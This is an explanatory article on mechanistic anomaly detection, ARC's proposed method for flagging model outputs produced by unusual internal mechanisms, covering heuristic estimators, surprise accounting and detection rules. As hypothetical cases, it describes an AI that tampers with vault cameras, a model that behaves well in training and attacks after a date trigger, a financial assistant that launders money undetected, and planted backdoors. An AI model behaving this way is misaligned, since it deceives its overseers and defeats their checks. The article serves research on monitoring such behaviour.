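# Mechanistic anomaly detection using explanations found by learned search

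## What does it mean for a model to behave as usual for an unusual reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to monitor machine-learning models. A detector flags an input when the model's output looks normal but comes from a different internal mechanism than usual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, suggested the idea in 2022. In its most ambitious version, an optimiser searches during training for a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour, and a fixed procedure then tests each new input against that explanation. Nobody has built a complete detector of this sort. So far there is a plan, some mathematics for parts of it, and experiments with simpler detectors.

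### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate those judgements, and the system searches for action sequences that the second model scores highly.

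Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some lead to footage of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, but others lead to the same footage, and get the same score, because somebody has swapped in a replica or tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever is in the room. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, but instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball.

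More cameras would help, up to a point. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, partly because a clever enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system is an odd and unstable arrangement. They start instead from the observation that the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast exactly what a tampered camera will show. The predictor therefore contains information about the tampering even though nothing in the footage reveals it.

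Developers could train an extra output to answer "is the diamond still there?" on cases simple enough for people to check, but the output could learn either of two methods. It could translate the predictor's internal information about the diamond into an answer, or it could compute what a person would conclude from the footage. Both would do equally well in training because they agree on every case people can check, but they would give different answers when people cannot see the tampering.

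Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and a training method that is equally likely to produce any system that performs optimally in training. Under those assumptions, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and their pattern is learnable, then every fully capable system simulates the evaluator. The first result shows that a risk exists but not how large it is, and gradient descent might favour the honest system in practice. Still, even perfect feedback on behaviour does not guarantee an honest system, which is a good reason to look at what happens inside the model.

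### The normal reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022, drops the idea of questioning the model and asks why it made its prediction. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

The question of why the model predicts stable diamonds is ambiguous. One answer is that training pushed it to match reality, and real diamonds stay where people put them. Christiano sets that answer aside. After training, the model is just a set of weights, and it should be possible to explain how those weights turn these inputs into such a specific pattern: millions of pixels that form a diamond, several cameras that agree about one object, and the same object in frame after frame. An explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs is a mechanistic explanation.

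Suppose the predictor contains something like a physics simulation. On ordinary footage, the explanation for the unchanging picture might be that the cameras pick up photons from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and built something to match. If the robber rigs the camera instead, the image no longer depends on photons from the diamond. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation, because a diamond normally keeps its structure when disturbances are too small to alter it, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave everything as it was.

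Christiano goes further and suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, one could define whatever the robber did as not stealing it. This definition requires an explanation that divides the world roughly as people would, and a trained network may not contain anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms.

The abstract version of the problem needs no diamonds. Let $f$ be a function from inputs to real numbers, made up of the model together with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let $D$ be the trusted data: inputs on which the developers believe the behaviour arises in the intended way. On $D$ the value of $f$ varies around its mean, $E[f]$. Then comes a new input $x^*$, and the question is how much of the deviation

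$$f(x^*) - E[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much from new ones.

Suppose the score for "appears safe" averages 0.6 on the trusted data and is 1.0 on the new input, a deviation of 0.4. If the factors that change the score on trusted data, such as the strength of the locks, explain the whole 0.4, the input is normal. If they explain only 0.1, some other mechanism produced the remaining 0.3, and the input is a mechanistic anomaly.

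In 2024 ARC restated the definition in terms of loss, the number that training tries to reduce. An input is a mechanistic anomaly if the model gets a low loss on it, but for a "different reason" than the reason for its low average loss on the training distribution. The quotation marks are ARC's, and the definition is only as precise as the notion of a reason. Researchers outside ARC face the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the task as flagging actions that a model takes for abnormal reasons, and notes that this requires confidence about what counts as one mechanism within the network. Current methods for decomposing networks find which learned features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are. However, it is possible to notice that a mechanism is new without being able to describe it in words.

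*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) poses the problem without a formal explanation. A defender has a trained model, no information about its training, and a set of trusted examples. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with those examples or from mechanisms absent from them. The comparison is based on how much two inputs depend on the same parameters.

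### Why this is not ordinary outlier detection

Conventional anomaly detection relies on external properties. Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of a widget factory in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Nobody there can say what a bad widget looks like, but the average widget is fine, so the factory measures each one and discards any that lie several standard deviations from the mean. The equivalent for a model would be to discard inputs that look unusual. A mechanistic detector flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, which can be entirely different inputs.

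If a model that has learned to add is given two numbers larger than any it has been given before, the input is an outlier. But if the model adds them with its usual algorithm, Xu would not want a detector to flag the input. Xu also describes the opposite case, a model that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks from then on. Training stops at day 40. The input on day 50 hardly differs from the input on day 49. But any explanation of why the model behaved well in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result, and on day 50 the result is different. This is why ARC hopes the method could also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because good behaviour temporarily serves some other goal.

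The output may not differ either. In one of ARC's examples for language models, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong. The model could write the same wrong answer because it lacks the right one or because it represents the character as ignorant.

A detector misses an anomaly when it fails to flag an input with an abnormal mechanism, and it raises a false alarm when it flags an input although nothing bad is happening. Because a false alarm is defined by harm rather than by mechanism, a detector can raise one even when it correctly identifies a new mechanism. For example, if the vault's AI stops a robber with a trick that never occurred in the trusted data, the mechanism is new, but flagging the input is still a false alarm.

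Filan put it to Xu that the scheme is useful only if bad behaviour and new mechanisms mostly occur together. Xu had a reasonable answer for the easy case, in which new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted inputs, even a detector that flags every mechanism it has not seen before should raise false alarms at a rate of around one in a million, and more trusted data would lower the rate. This bound no longer holds once the distribution changes.

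### Explanations that fall short of proof

To test an input against an explanation, a computer needs the explanation in a formal language. ARC wants to use heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs, because it doesn't expect anyone to prove that the weights of a complex predictor give rise to stable diamonds. A heuristic argument is a formal argument about a mathematical quantity. It may change an estimate of that quantity without proving anything, and later arguments may overturn it.

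The procedure that turns such arguments into numbers is a heuristic estimator, written $G(Y \mid \pi)$. It takes a quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\pi$, and returns a best guess for $Y$ in light of them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, show the intended behaviour on a toy problem. Take the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120, pick out the sixth digit after the decimal point of each, and let $Y$ be the sum of those twenty digits. With no further information each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, for an average of 4.5, so the estimate should be

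$$G(Y \mid \varnothing) = 20 \times 4.5 = 90.$$

Now add an argument $\pi_{101}$, a short calculation which shows that the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5. The estimate becomes

$$G(Y \mid \pi_{101}) = 5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5.$$

The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Given all twenty calculations, the estimator returns the true sum, 78.

The nineteen digits stayed at 4.5 in the second step because of the presumption of independence. The estimator treats quantities as unrelated until it is given an argument that relates them, so a fact about $\sqrt{101}$ doesn't change its estimate for $\sqrt{102}$. The first argument was correct, yet it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, slightly further from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, expect this of even an ideal estimator, because valid arguments can make an estimate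 worse by chance, and someone who looks for such arguments will usually find them.

Their leading example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as unrelated by default gives a probability of about $1/\ln^2 N$ that both are true. They are in fact slightly related (if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime), and the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same default fails completely for $x$ and $x+1$, because one of the two is always even.

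A computation can contain hidden relations in the same way. Christiano and colleagues work through a small logic circuit with three random bits as input, in which the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating every gate as independent gives each of the two earlier gates a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, and the last gate a 30/64 chance. The last gate's true chance is 2/8, because the two earlier gates share an input. An explanation of the circuit would have to include that fact, and an explanation of a neural network would have to include a vast number of facts like it.

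ARC compares the heuristic estimator to a proof checker, a program that decides whether a purported proof of a mathematical statement is valid. Just as a proof checker doesn't look for proofs, the estimator doesn't look for arguments; it works out what the arguments it is given imply. If an argument proves that $Y$ lies between two bounds, the estimate should lie between them too. The main difference is that a checker can't confirm a statement until it receives a valid proof, while the estimator always returns a number. When an important argument is missing, the estimator returns a confident-looking guess instead of an error message.

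Unlike proof checkers, which are everyday software, the general heuristic estimator is still hypothetical. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties a sensible estimator should have, such as that its estimate for a sum equals the sum of its estimates for the terms. They knew of no estimator that had all six.

### The three tasks

ARC's plan therefore has three tasks: define what an explanation is, find one for a given model's behaviour, and test whether it covers a particular instance. Heuristic arguments are ARC's candidate for the definition, though ARC said that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's technique for checking hypotheses about a network's internals, might also work. The rough idea for the test is to estimate the model's loss on the new input from the explanation alone, and to be suspicious if the estimate is high but the actual loss is low.

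At the end of 2022, ARC was devoting about a third of its research to the definition and about another third to the test, which it studied on the assumption that explanations would be available. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible, by this plan or any other.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has since become less central to ARC's work. In a personal account from 2026, an ARC researcher describes it as an optional ingredient, mostly set aside for now, and writes that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to run ARC the same year, still wants to use explanations to detect misalignment, but writes in *Returning to ARC* that the bottleneck is probably finding them at all. Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds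 that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. If that were true, gradient descent, which produced the behaviour, could produce the explanation too.

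## How would a search find an explanation while the model is being trained?

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss. To find an explanation the same way, developers need a number that measures how good an explanation is, and the heuristic estimator is supposed to provide it. A computer runs the estimator with a candidate explanation π, compares the estimate with what the model does on the trusted data, and turns the comparison into a score. Nobody has to read the explanation, which is important because ARC expects it to be about as large as the network and just as hard to understand.

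### Answers that are easy to check

Commenting on ARC's 2022 proposal, Charlie Steiner suspected that it needed a second AI to judge whether the first was reasoning normally, and perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. The detector searches for an explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted data. Then, for each new input, it searches for a part of that explanation that still accounts for almost all of the trusted behaviour but not for the new input. Christiano described both steps as "solving problems in NP".

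NP is the class of problems, such as large Sudokus, for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, however long it takes to find one. In Christiano's scheme, the estimator checks the explanations that the optimiser returns. A useless explanation gets a bad score, so the developers don't have to trust the optimiser as they would have to trust a second AI's opinion.

Knowing that the problem is in NP doesn't tell us whether the search will succeed, because many problems in NP have no known fast solution. A quick check can also confirm only that an explanation reaches a given score. It can't rule out a better one, so a search that stops too early may return an explanation that passes the check but leaves out a mechanism.

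### The argument from size

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, also from 2022, says there is no simple intuitive story for why the search should be computationally feasible, but it offers an argument that starts from the size of explanations. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. One might hope to write down a heuristic argument with at most that many parameters for a simple fact about its behaviour, such as that the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated. No person could follow such an argument, but a computer might find it.

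An explanation's size limits how many candidates a search has to try. Suppose 20 bits are enough to specify a toy model, and someone finds the model by trying all of the roughly one million possibilities. If the explanation also fits into 20 bits, finding it takes about another million tries, so the total number of tries only doubles. If the explanation needs 40 bits, the second search would take about a trillion tries.

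Real training is closer to local search than to trying every possibility. Local search makes a small random change to the model and keeps it if the loss improves. Here the argument has to hold at each step. If there is a good explanation of the model at step $N$, turning that explanation into a good one for step $N+1$ must take a change no larger than the change to the model.

The stepwise version also shows why the search should run during training rather than afterwards. Suppose training builds a model in 100 steps, and each step selects a change that takes 10 bits to specify. Searching for a matching 10-bit change to the explanation takes about 1,000 tries after each step, or about 100,000 in total. Someone with only the finished model might have to search for all 1,000 bits at once, and the number of possibilities would have 302 digits. The stepwise search also starts from an easy case,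 since an untrained network has random weights and no learned structure to explain. Gradient descent is harder to analyse than local search, but ARC thought that an argument for one would very plausibly extend to the other.

### Gliders

ARC itself pointed out that explanations aren't always smaller than the things they explain. Its counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but they produce gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and much larger patterns too. If activity in one place tends to be followed by activity in another, the explanation may be that some pattern travels between them. A pattern of 250 cells already takes more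 bits to describe than the rules do, and such patterns can be arbitrarily large.

A search that was allowed only as many bits as the rules contain would never find gliders. ARC's solution is to search by simulation. Gliders can produce a strong correlation only if they are common, and they are common only if random starting positions often produce them. So the searcher can fill a grid with random cells, run the rules, and look for patterns that persist. If the searcher uses as much computation as the model uses to simulate random cells, it should find gliders about as quickly as the model does. In this example, the search can even take less computation than a single forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input.

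The repaired conjecture is that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. Under this conjecture, the search can use about as much compute as training did to explain structure that training selected, and about as much as running the model takes to explain structure that emerges by itself when the model runs. This division is sensible for the cases ARC considered, but ARC had no proof that every structure belongs to one of these two kinds. Its evidence was that it had looked for clear counterexamples and found none.

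If the conjecture is false, ARC suspects a deeper problem. Some efficient program must be able to distinguish good actions from sensor tampering, or else even perfectly labelled examples couldn't teach a model the difference. In another comment on ARC's proposal, Christiano also asked for counterexamples to this weaker claim, meaning circuits that produce the same output through two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient program can tell apart. An example from number theory comes close. If $n$ is prime, then $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every whole number $x$. The same holds for a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561. A test based on this fact can therefore pass for two different reasons, but a small change to the test efficiently separates them. Christiano wanted to know whether that was luck or an instance of a general rule.

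### Counting surprise

The search still needs its score. The one that ARC proposes in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out by chance, or the free choices it contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks once the explanation is known. Without the first term, the best explanation would be a list of every output the model ever produced, and without the second it would be an empty one.

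ARC illustrates the score with a small logic circuit. The same eight true-or-false inputs feed its top and bottom halves. Each half is a tree of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without any explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads.

The first clue is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit. Each TRUE now carries $\log_2(1/0.75)$ bits, about 0.415 instead of 1.

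The second clue is how the NOT gates are arranged. Every place in the top half where a NOT gate could go has a matching place in the bottom half. In the first layer exactly one of the two places has a NOT gate, and in all later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so the pattern costs 15 bits. It means that matching signals in the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 in the first layer and halves with each layer after that, to −0.125 at the last gate. Two signals that tend to disagree are less likely to be false together, and the chance of TRUE rises to

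$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125.$$

The last clue is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 bits, one for each of the 7 pairs of gates. Together with the earlier clues, it implies that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two halves always outputs true.

| Explanation so far | Bits it costs | Surprise left | Total |
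|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates match up as described | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| AND and OR gates swap between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation is a proof, but the two before it are not, so a proof checker would reject both. Surprise accounting gives them partial credit. For example, the observation about the OR gate cuts the total surprise by more than half. A search can use this partial credit to measure whether its explanations are improving.

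However, if a search adds one fact at a time, its score will get worse before it gets better. The 15 facts about NOT gates add 15 bits to the score and save barely more than that. Following a single input all the way to the last gate takes four of those facts. By the same arithmetic, they create a correlation of only −1/64 at that gate, which saves about 1.9 bits, less than the 4 bits they add. Following the next input along the same branch adds only one bit for a similar saving, but a purely greedy search would never get that far.

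How does anyone know when to stop? ARC knows that 23 bits is the best possible total here, barring a fluke, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying its negation into the bottom half. Twenty-three separate choices had to come out right for the circuit always to output TRUE. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there's no reason to expect a better explanation. If a network simply memorised some facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation there is. (Which facts a search may accept in that way, as empirical regularities, is a contested matter.)

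### What the search would adjust

An optimiser needs explanations in a fixed format with parameters it can adjust, rather than sentences such as "the last gate is OR". The simplest such format is a mask, a table with a one or a zero for every pair of quantities in a computation. The estimator calculates the mean and variance of each quantity step by step, using the quantities before it. It treats two quantities as independent unless the mask has a one for that pair, in which case it also calculates their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together.

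As an illustration, let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. A program computes $a = z_1 + z_2$ and $b = z_1 + z_3$, and outputs the product $ab$. With an empty mask the estimate for the average output is $0 \times 0 = 0$. The true average is 1, because $a$ and $b$ both contain $z_1$. If the mask has a one for the pair $(a, b)$, the estimator gets it right:

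$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = 0 + 1 = 1.$$

The mask specifies only which covariances to compute, and the estimator derives their values from the program. The search then consists of choosing which entries to set to one. A computation with 10,000 internal quantities has about 50 million pairs, and most of their entries should stay at zero. Since gradient descent can't flip a bit from zero to one, a practical version would probably let the entries take values in between.

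Surprise accounting is less clear-cut here than in the logic circuit. Suppose the score includes a one-bit penalty for the entry $(a, b)$, and the estimator describes the output as a bell curve. The curve has mean 0 and variance 4 without the entry, and mean 1 and variance 5 with it. The second curve describes the actual outputs better, by about 0.2 bits per sample. This improvement outweighs the penalty if the score counts six samples, but not if it counts five. In the logic circuit the number was 256, the total number of inputs. A program whose inputs can be any real numbers has no such natural total, and ARC's formula doesn't specify a number to use instead.

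How the score should penalize the mask is also unsettled. One could count its entries, measure how far it moves the estimator's representation of the internal quantities from the default, or count the extra computation it causes. The first two agree on the logic circuit, but nobody has shown that they agree in general. The choice affects which explanation scores best, so someone has to make several decisions that the theory leaves open before the score can be computed.

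Activation models are a richer format. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and output, and an activation model is a probability distribution over them. The simplest kind is built layer by layer. The procedure starts with a distribution over the inputs, calculates how the first layer changes it, replaces the result with the closest distribution of some manageable type, such as a multidimensional bell curve, and repeats this for the next layer. With bell curves, this amounts to covariance propagation. A more flexible model could learn its own features. ARC mentions variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct data, as one possible place for an explanation's free parameters.

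In ARC's outline, the search therefore starts with a generic explanation that has free parameters, and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise total surprise while the model is being trained. ARC expects that the search has to run alongside training because the explanation must take account of how training shaped the model, including any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training). An anomaly detector can then use the finished explanation.

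Layer-by-layer models are known to miss relationships between the computations in different layers. Suppose the first layer takes an input $x$ and passes on both $x$ and $h(x)$, where $h$ is a function so scrambled that its one-bit output looks random. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But the activation model for the middle layer can only treat $h(x)$ as a coin flip unrelated to $x$, so it predicts that the network will output 1 only half the time. A description of one layer's activations can't include the fact that both layers compute the same function.

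A joint model of all the layers could represent the repeated function as one shared cause, but there is no general method for deriving such a model from a network's weights. Fitting a distribution to recorded activations would be easy, but the explanation would lose most of what made it mechanistic. A distribution fitted to a single layer doesn't describe how that layer's activations lead to the output, and checking new inputs against it is ordinary outlier detection on internal activations.

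### One explanation for the whole model

In the original scheme, the search had to decide how much of a limited explanation to devote to each aspect of the model's behaviour. By 2026, ARC had changed the scheme to avoid that decision. It replaced the single estimator with a family of estimators, $G_m(Y \mid \pi)$, where $m$ is a compute budget. A single explanation π now covers the whole model instead of being tailored to one quantity $Y$, such as the loss. A network with a trillion parameters should need an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. π records the structure that training put into the network. The estimator handles everything without structure, and becomes more accurate as $m$ grows.

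ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, sets a standard for how good the estimates should be. The obvious way to learn a model's average output is to run it on $m$ random inputs and take the mean. An estimator with the same amount of computation should do at least as well. If $V$ is the variance of the model's output, then on average

$$\big(G_m(Y \mid \pi) - Y\big)^2 \le \frac{V}{m}.$$

The obvious way to cheat is to write the value of $Y$ into the explanation. ARC blocks this by requiring estimates to be good on average over randomly chosen questions. An explanation of limited size can't list all the answers, so it has to contain something from which the estimator can derive them. A very specific question may still need its own extra advice, about as long as the question.

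The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a term that ARC hasn't managed to define formally. Roughly, it may never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 about 49% of the time, where the default estimate would be 50%. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter but not the 49%, because there is no reason behind that number. With enough compute, the estimator runs all 1,024 combinations and gets the exact answer, whereas random sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect that the average isn't 50%. With less compute, the estimator runs as many combinations as it can and counts half of the rest as 1s.

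*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimator of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Because the weights are random, the estimator needs no explanation. It passes cumulants from layer to layer, which are statistics that include means, covariances and relations among three or more activations. The compute budget determines the highest order of cumulant that the estimator tracks. In the basic version, if the network is wide enough, tracking one more order multiplies the running time by roughly the network's width and divides the squared error by roughly the same factor.

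The estimator drops the high-order relations, which is safe only when the weights are random. In a trained network, those relations may matter most. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. They think identifying the structured part probably requires looking at how training went, and they leave the method to future work.

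### Learning the explanation from the training run

ARC has turned the hope of learning an explanation alongside the model into a conjecture that it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ starts from a string of random bits $s$, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and produces the parameters $\theta = T(s)$. The conjecture is that every such $T$ has a partner $E$, an explaining algorithm that starts from the same random bits, produces an explanation $\pi = E(s)$ good enough to meet the standard above, and satisfies

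$$\mathrm{Time}(E) \le O(\mathrm{Time}(T)).$$

In other words, the explainer may take at most a fixed multiple of the time that training takes. Because it has the same random bits as training, it can follow every step and add to π whenever training adds structure to θ. If the explainer takes exactly as long as training, a developer pays twice as much for the model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. However, the conjecture is only that $E$ exists, and it doesn't include a method for building $E$ from $T$.

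This approach also gives up part of what made NP attractive in 2022, the safeguard that anyone could check a finished explanation. Suppose training tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is far from anything its structure would suggest. An explainer that followed the process can record that the setting is unusual, but it has no short evidence to offer, so the estimator has to use the record without checking it. ARC accepts this because a solution would come with a guarantee that estimates are accurate on average over training runs. Doing without that trust would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a large model. The later version therefore relies on the explainer being sound, which is harder to establish when the explainer is itself the product of a learned search.

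ARC's most advanced work on trained networks deals with a network that has a single, very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. The explanation consists of large tables of coefficients that describe the network's function as a polynomial, and ARC believes it can learn these tables in parallel with training. In 2025 it was still working on how to compute an estimate from them. This requires an infinite sum, and brute force is fast enough only if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For deeper networks, or networks where every layer learns, it is still an open question what the tables should contain.

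It is even less clear what an explanation of a large model would look like. The best guess in the 2026 account of ARC's research is some form of compression. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned board games with no training data other than its games against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random bits completely describes the finished network, but using it requires repeating the training. Longer programs might produce the same network faster. The explanation might be a series of these programs, from which an estimator picks what it has enough compute to run. Another reason to watch training, according to the same account, is that finished weights could in principle be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recover their structure.

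There is no general procedure yet for noticing new structure as it appears in the weights, for writing it down, or for using it in an estimator once someone has pointed it out. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure on toy examples is a huge red flag. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo, its collection of very small models, would be a huge milestone. Christiano also says that ARC is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

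## How does the explanation decide whether one input is flagged?

Suppose the search has found an explanation π of the model's behaviour on the trusted data, and the model's output on a new input $x^*$ looks normal. ARC has proposed two rules for deciding whether to flag $x^*$. One compares the model's actual loss with an estimate, and the other checks whether any part of π is needed to explain the model's behaviour on $x^*$ but not on the trusted data.

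### Comparing the actual loss with an estimate

The simpler rule comes from Christiano and colleagues. Write $L(x)$ for the model's loss on input $x$. The search has to find an explanation π for which

$$G\big(E_{x \sim D}[L(x)] \mid \pi\big)$$

is low. Without any arguments, the estimator has no information about the structure of the weights, so it should return the loss of a network with random weights, which is high. If π brings the estimate down to roughly the true average, π explains why the model does well on the trusted data.

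For a new input with a low actual loss, the detector then calculates $G(L(x^*) \mid \pi)$, the loss expected from the reasons in π alone. If this estimate is low, the usual reasons account for the good result, and the input passes. If the estimate is high, the model did well for some other reason, and the detector flags the input. The rule ignores inputs with a high actual loss. In a reply to a comment on ARC's 2022 post, Christiano says he is much less worried about predictions that are simply wrong, because developers can train on the new data to correct them.

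Suppose a random network has a loss of 8, the trained model averages 0.5 on the trusted data, and π gives an estimate of 0.6 for that average. On a new input, the actual loss is 0.4. The input would pass if π gave an estimate of 0.7 for it, but would be flagged if the estimate were 7. ARC gives the example of a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. Its loss is low on the trusted data because it makes good investments. Its loss is also low on $x^*$, but because it launders money in a way the loss function doesn't detect. An explanation based on good investments wouldn't predict a low loss on $x^*$.

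The rule doesn't set a cut-off between "low" and "high", so developers would have to pick one. Two properties that ARC wants from an ideal estimator would at least limit false alarms on trusted data. Its estimate for an average should equal the average of its estimates for the individual inputs, and if π includes a proof that losses are never negative, no estimate should be negative. Then, if the average estimate on trusted inputs were 0.6, at most a tenth of them could have an estimate of 6 or more.

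It is less clear what information about $x^*$ the estimator should get. In a related proposal, ARC wants to predict what a slow, trusted model would output, and gives the estimator a complete record of what a fast, untrusted model computed on $x^*$. This makes sense there because the estimator is predicting a different model's output. In the loss rule, a complete record would include the model's own output and so reveal the loss, which means the estimate would always be right and the detector would never flag anything.

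A talk by Neyman suggests an intermediate approach. The explanation involves certain features of the model's activations, such as the product of three activations, and the detector predicts the result on $x^*$ from those features alone. If they are enough to predict that the model does well, the model isn't behaving anomalously.

One test case that ARC proposed shows how this might work. A Game of Life grid has two sensors, 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically, and each reports whether its cell is alive. In the trusted data, whenever the far sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 ticks after the near one, a glider has travelled from one to the other. On the new input, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. If the relevant feature in π is a glider on the path between the sensors, that feature is missing here, so π gives no reason to expect a live cell at the far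 sensor.

### Leaving out what the trusted data can spare

The loss rule can miss tampering that the explanation already covers. ARC points out that even if the trusted data contain no tampering, the process that generated them may give it some small probability, and the best explanation would then include it. Another of ARC's test cases has a similarly rare mechanism. A detector for a square in the middle of an image usually fires because someone put a square there, but with enough noise it occasionally fires because four unrelated lines happen to be in the right places. A complete explanation of why the detector fires covers both cases, so it would correctly predict the output on an image with four stray lines, and the loss rule would not flag the image.

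ARC's earlier rule, from 2022, deals with this by testing parts of the explanation. In the simplest case, a behaviour such as "the diamond appears safe" can come about for $N$ separate reasons, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ on the trusted data. The developers don't know which reasons are bad. However, if they prepared the data carefully, they may be confident that the bad ones together make up less than some small share ε, the tolerance. Any set of reasons $S$ with

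$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)(p_1 + \dots + p_N)$$

could then be the complete set of good reasons, and ARC calls such a set "plausibly good".

The general version replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations $\pi' \subseteq \pi$, which keep some of the mechanisms in π and drop others. Write $c_D(\pi')$ for the share of the trusted behaviour that $\pi'$ explains, and $c_{x^*}(\pi')$ for the share of the behaviour on the new input. The detector calculates

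$$\min_{\pi' \subseteq \pi,\; c_D(\pi') \ge 1-\varepsilon} c_{x^*}(\pi')$$

and flags $x^*$ if the result is low. In other words, it goes through every sub-explanation that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour, takes the one that covers least of the behaviour on $x^*$, and treats that as the worst case. When the system is choosing between plans for protecting the diamond, it keeps only plans that pass.

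If ε is larger than the share of the bad mechanisms, the sub-explanation that contains exactly the good ones covers more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. It is therefore among the candidates the detector checks, even though nobody can tell which one it is. If tampering alone produced the output on $x^*$, this sub-explanation explains none of that output, so the minimum is zero. This argument assumes that π is correct and that its good mechanisms can be separated from its bad ones.

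It doesn't matter if some explanation covers both the trusted data and the new input. In the discussion of ARC's post, Christiano tells the commenter Ramana Kumar that this is fine as long as there is another that covers the trusted data but not the new input. (Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano words the last step the other way round and calls an input suspicious if no such sub-explanation can be found. The post has it as described here, and the reversed version would let tampering pass.)

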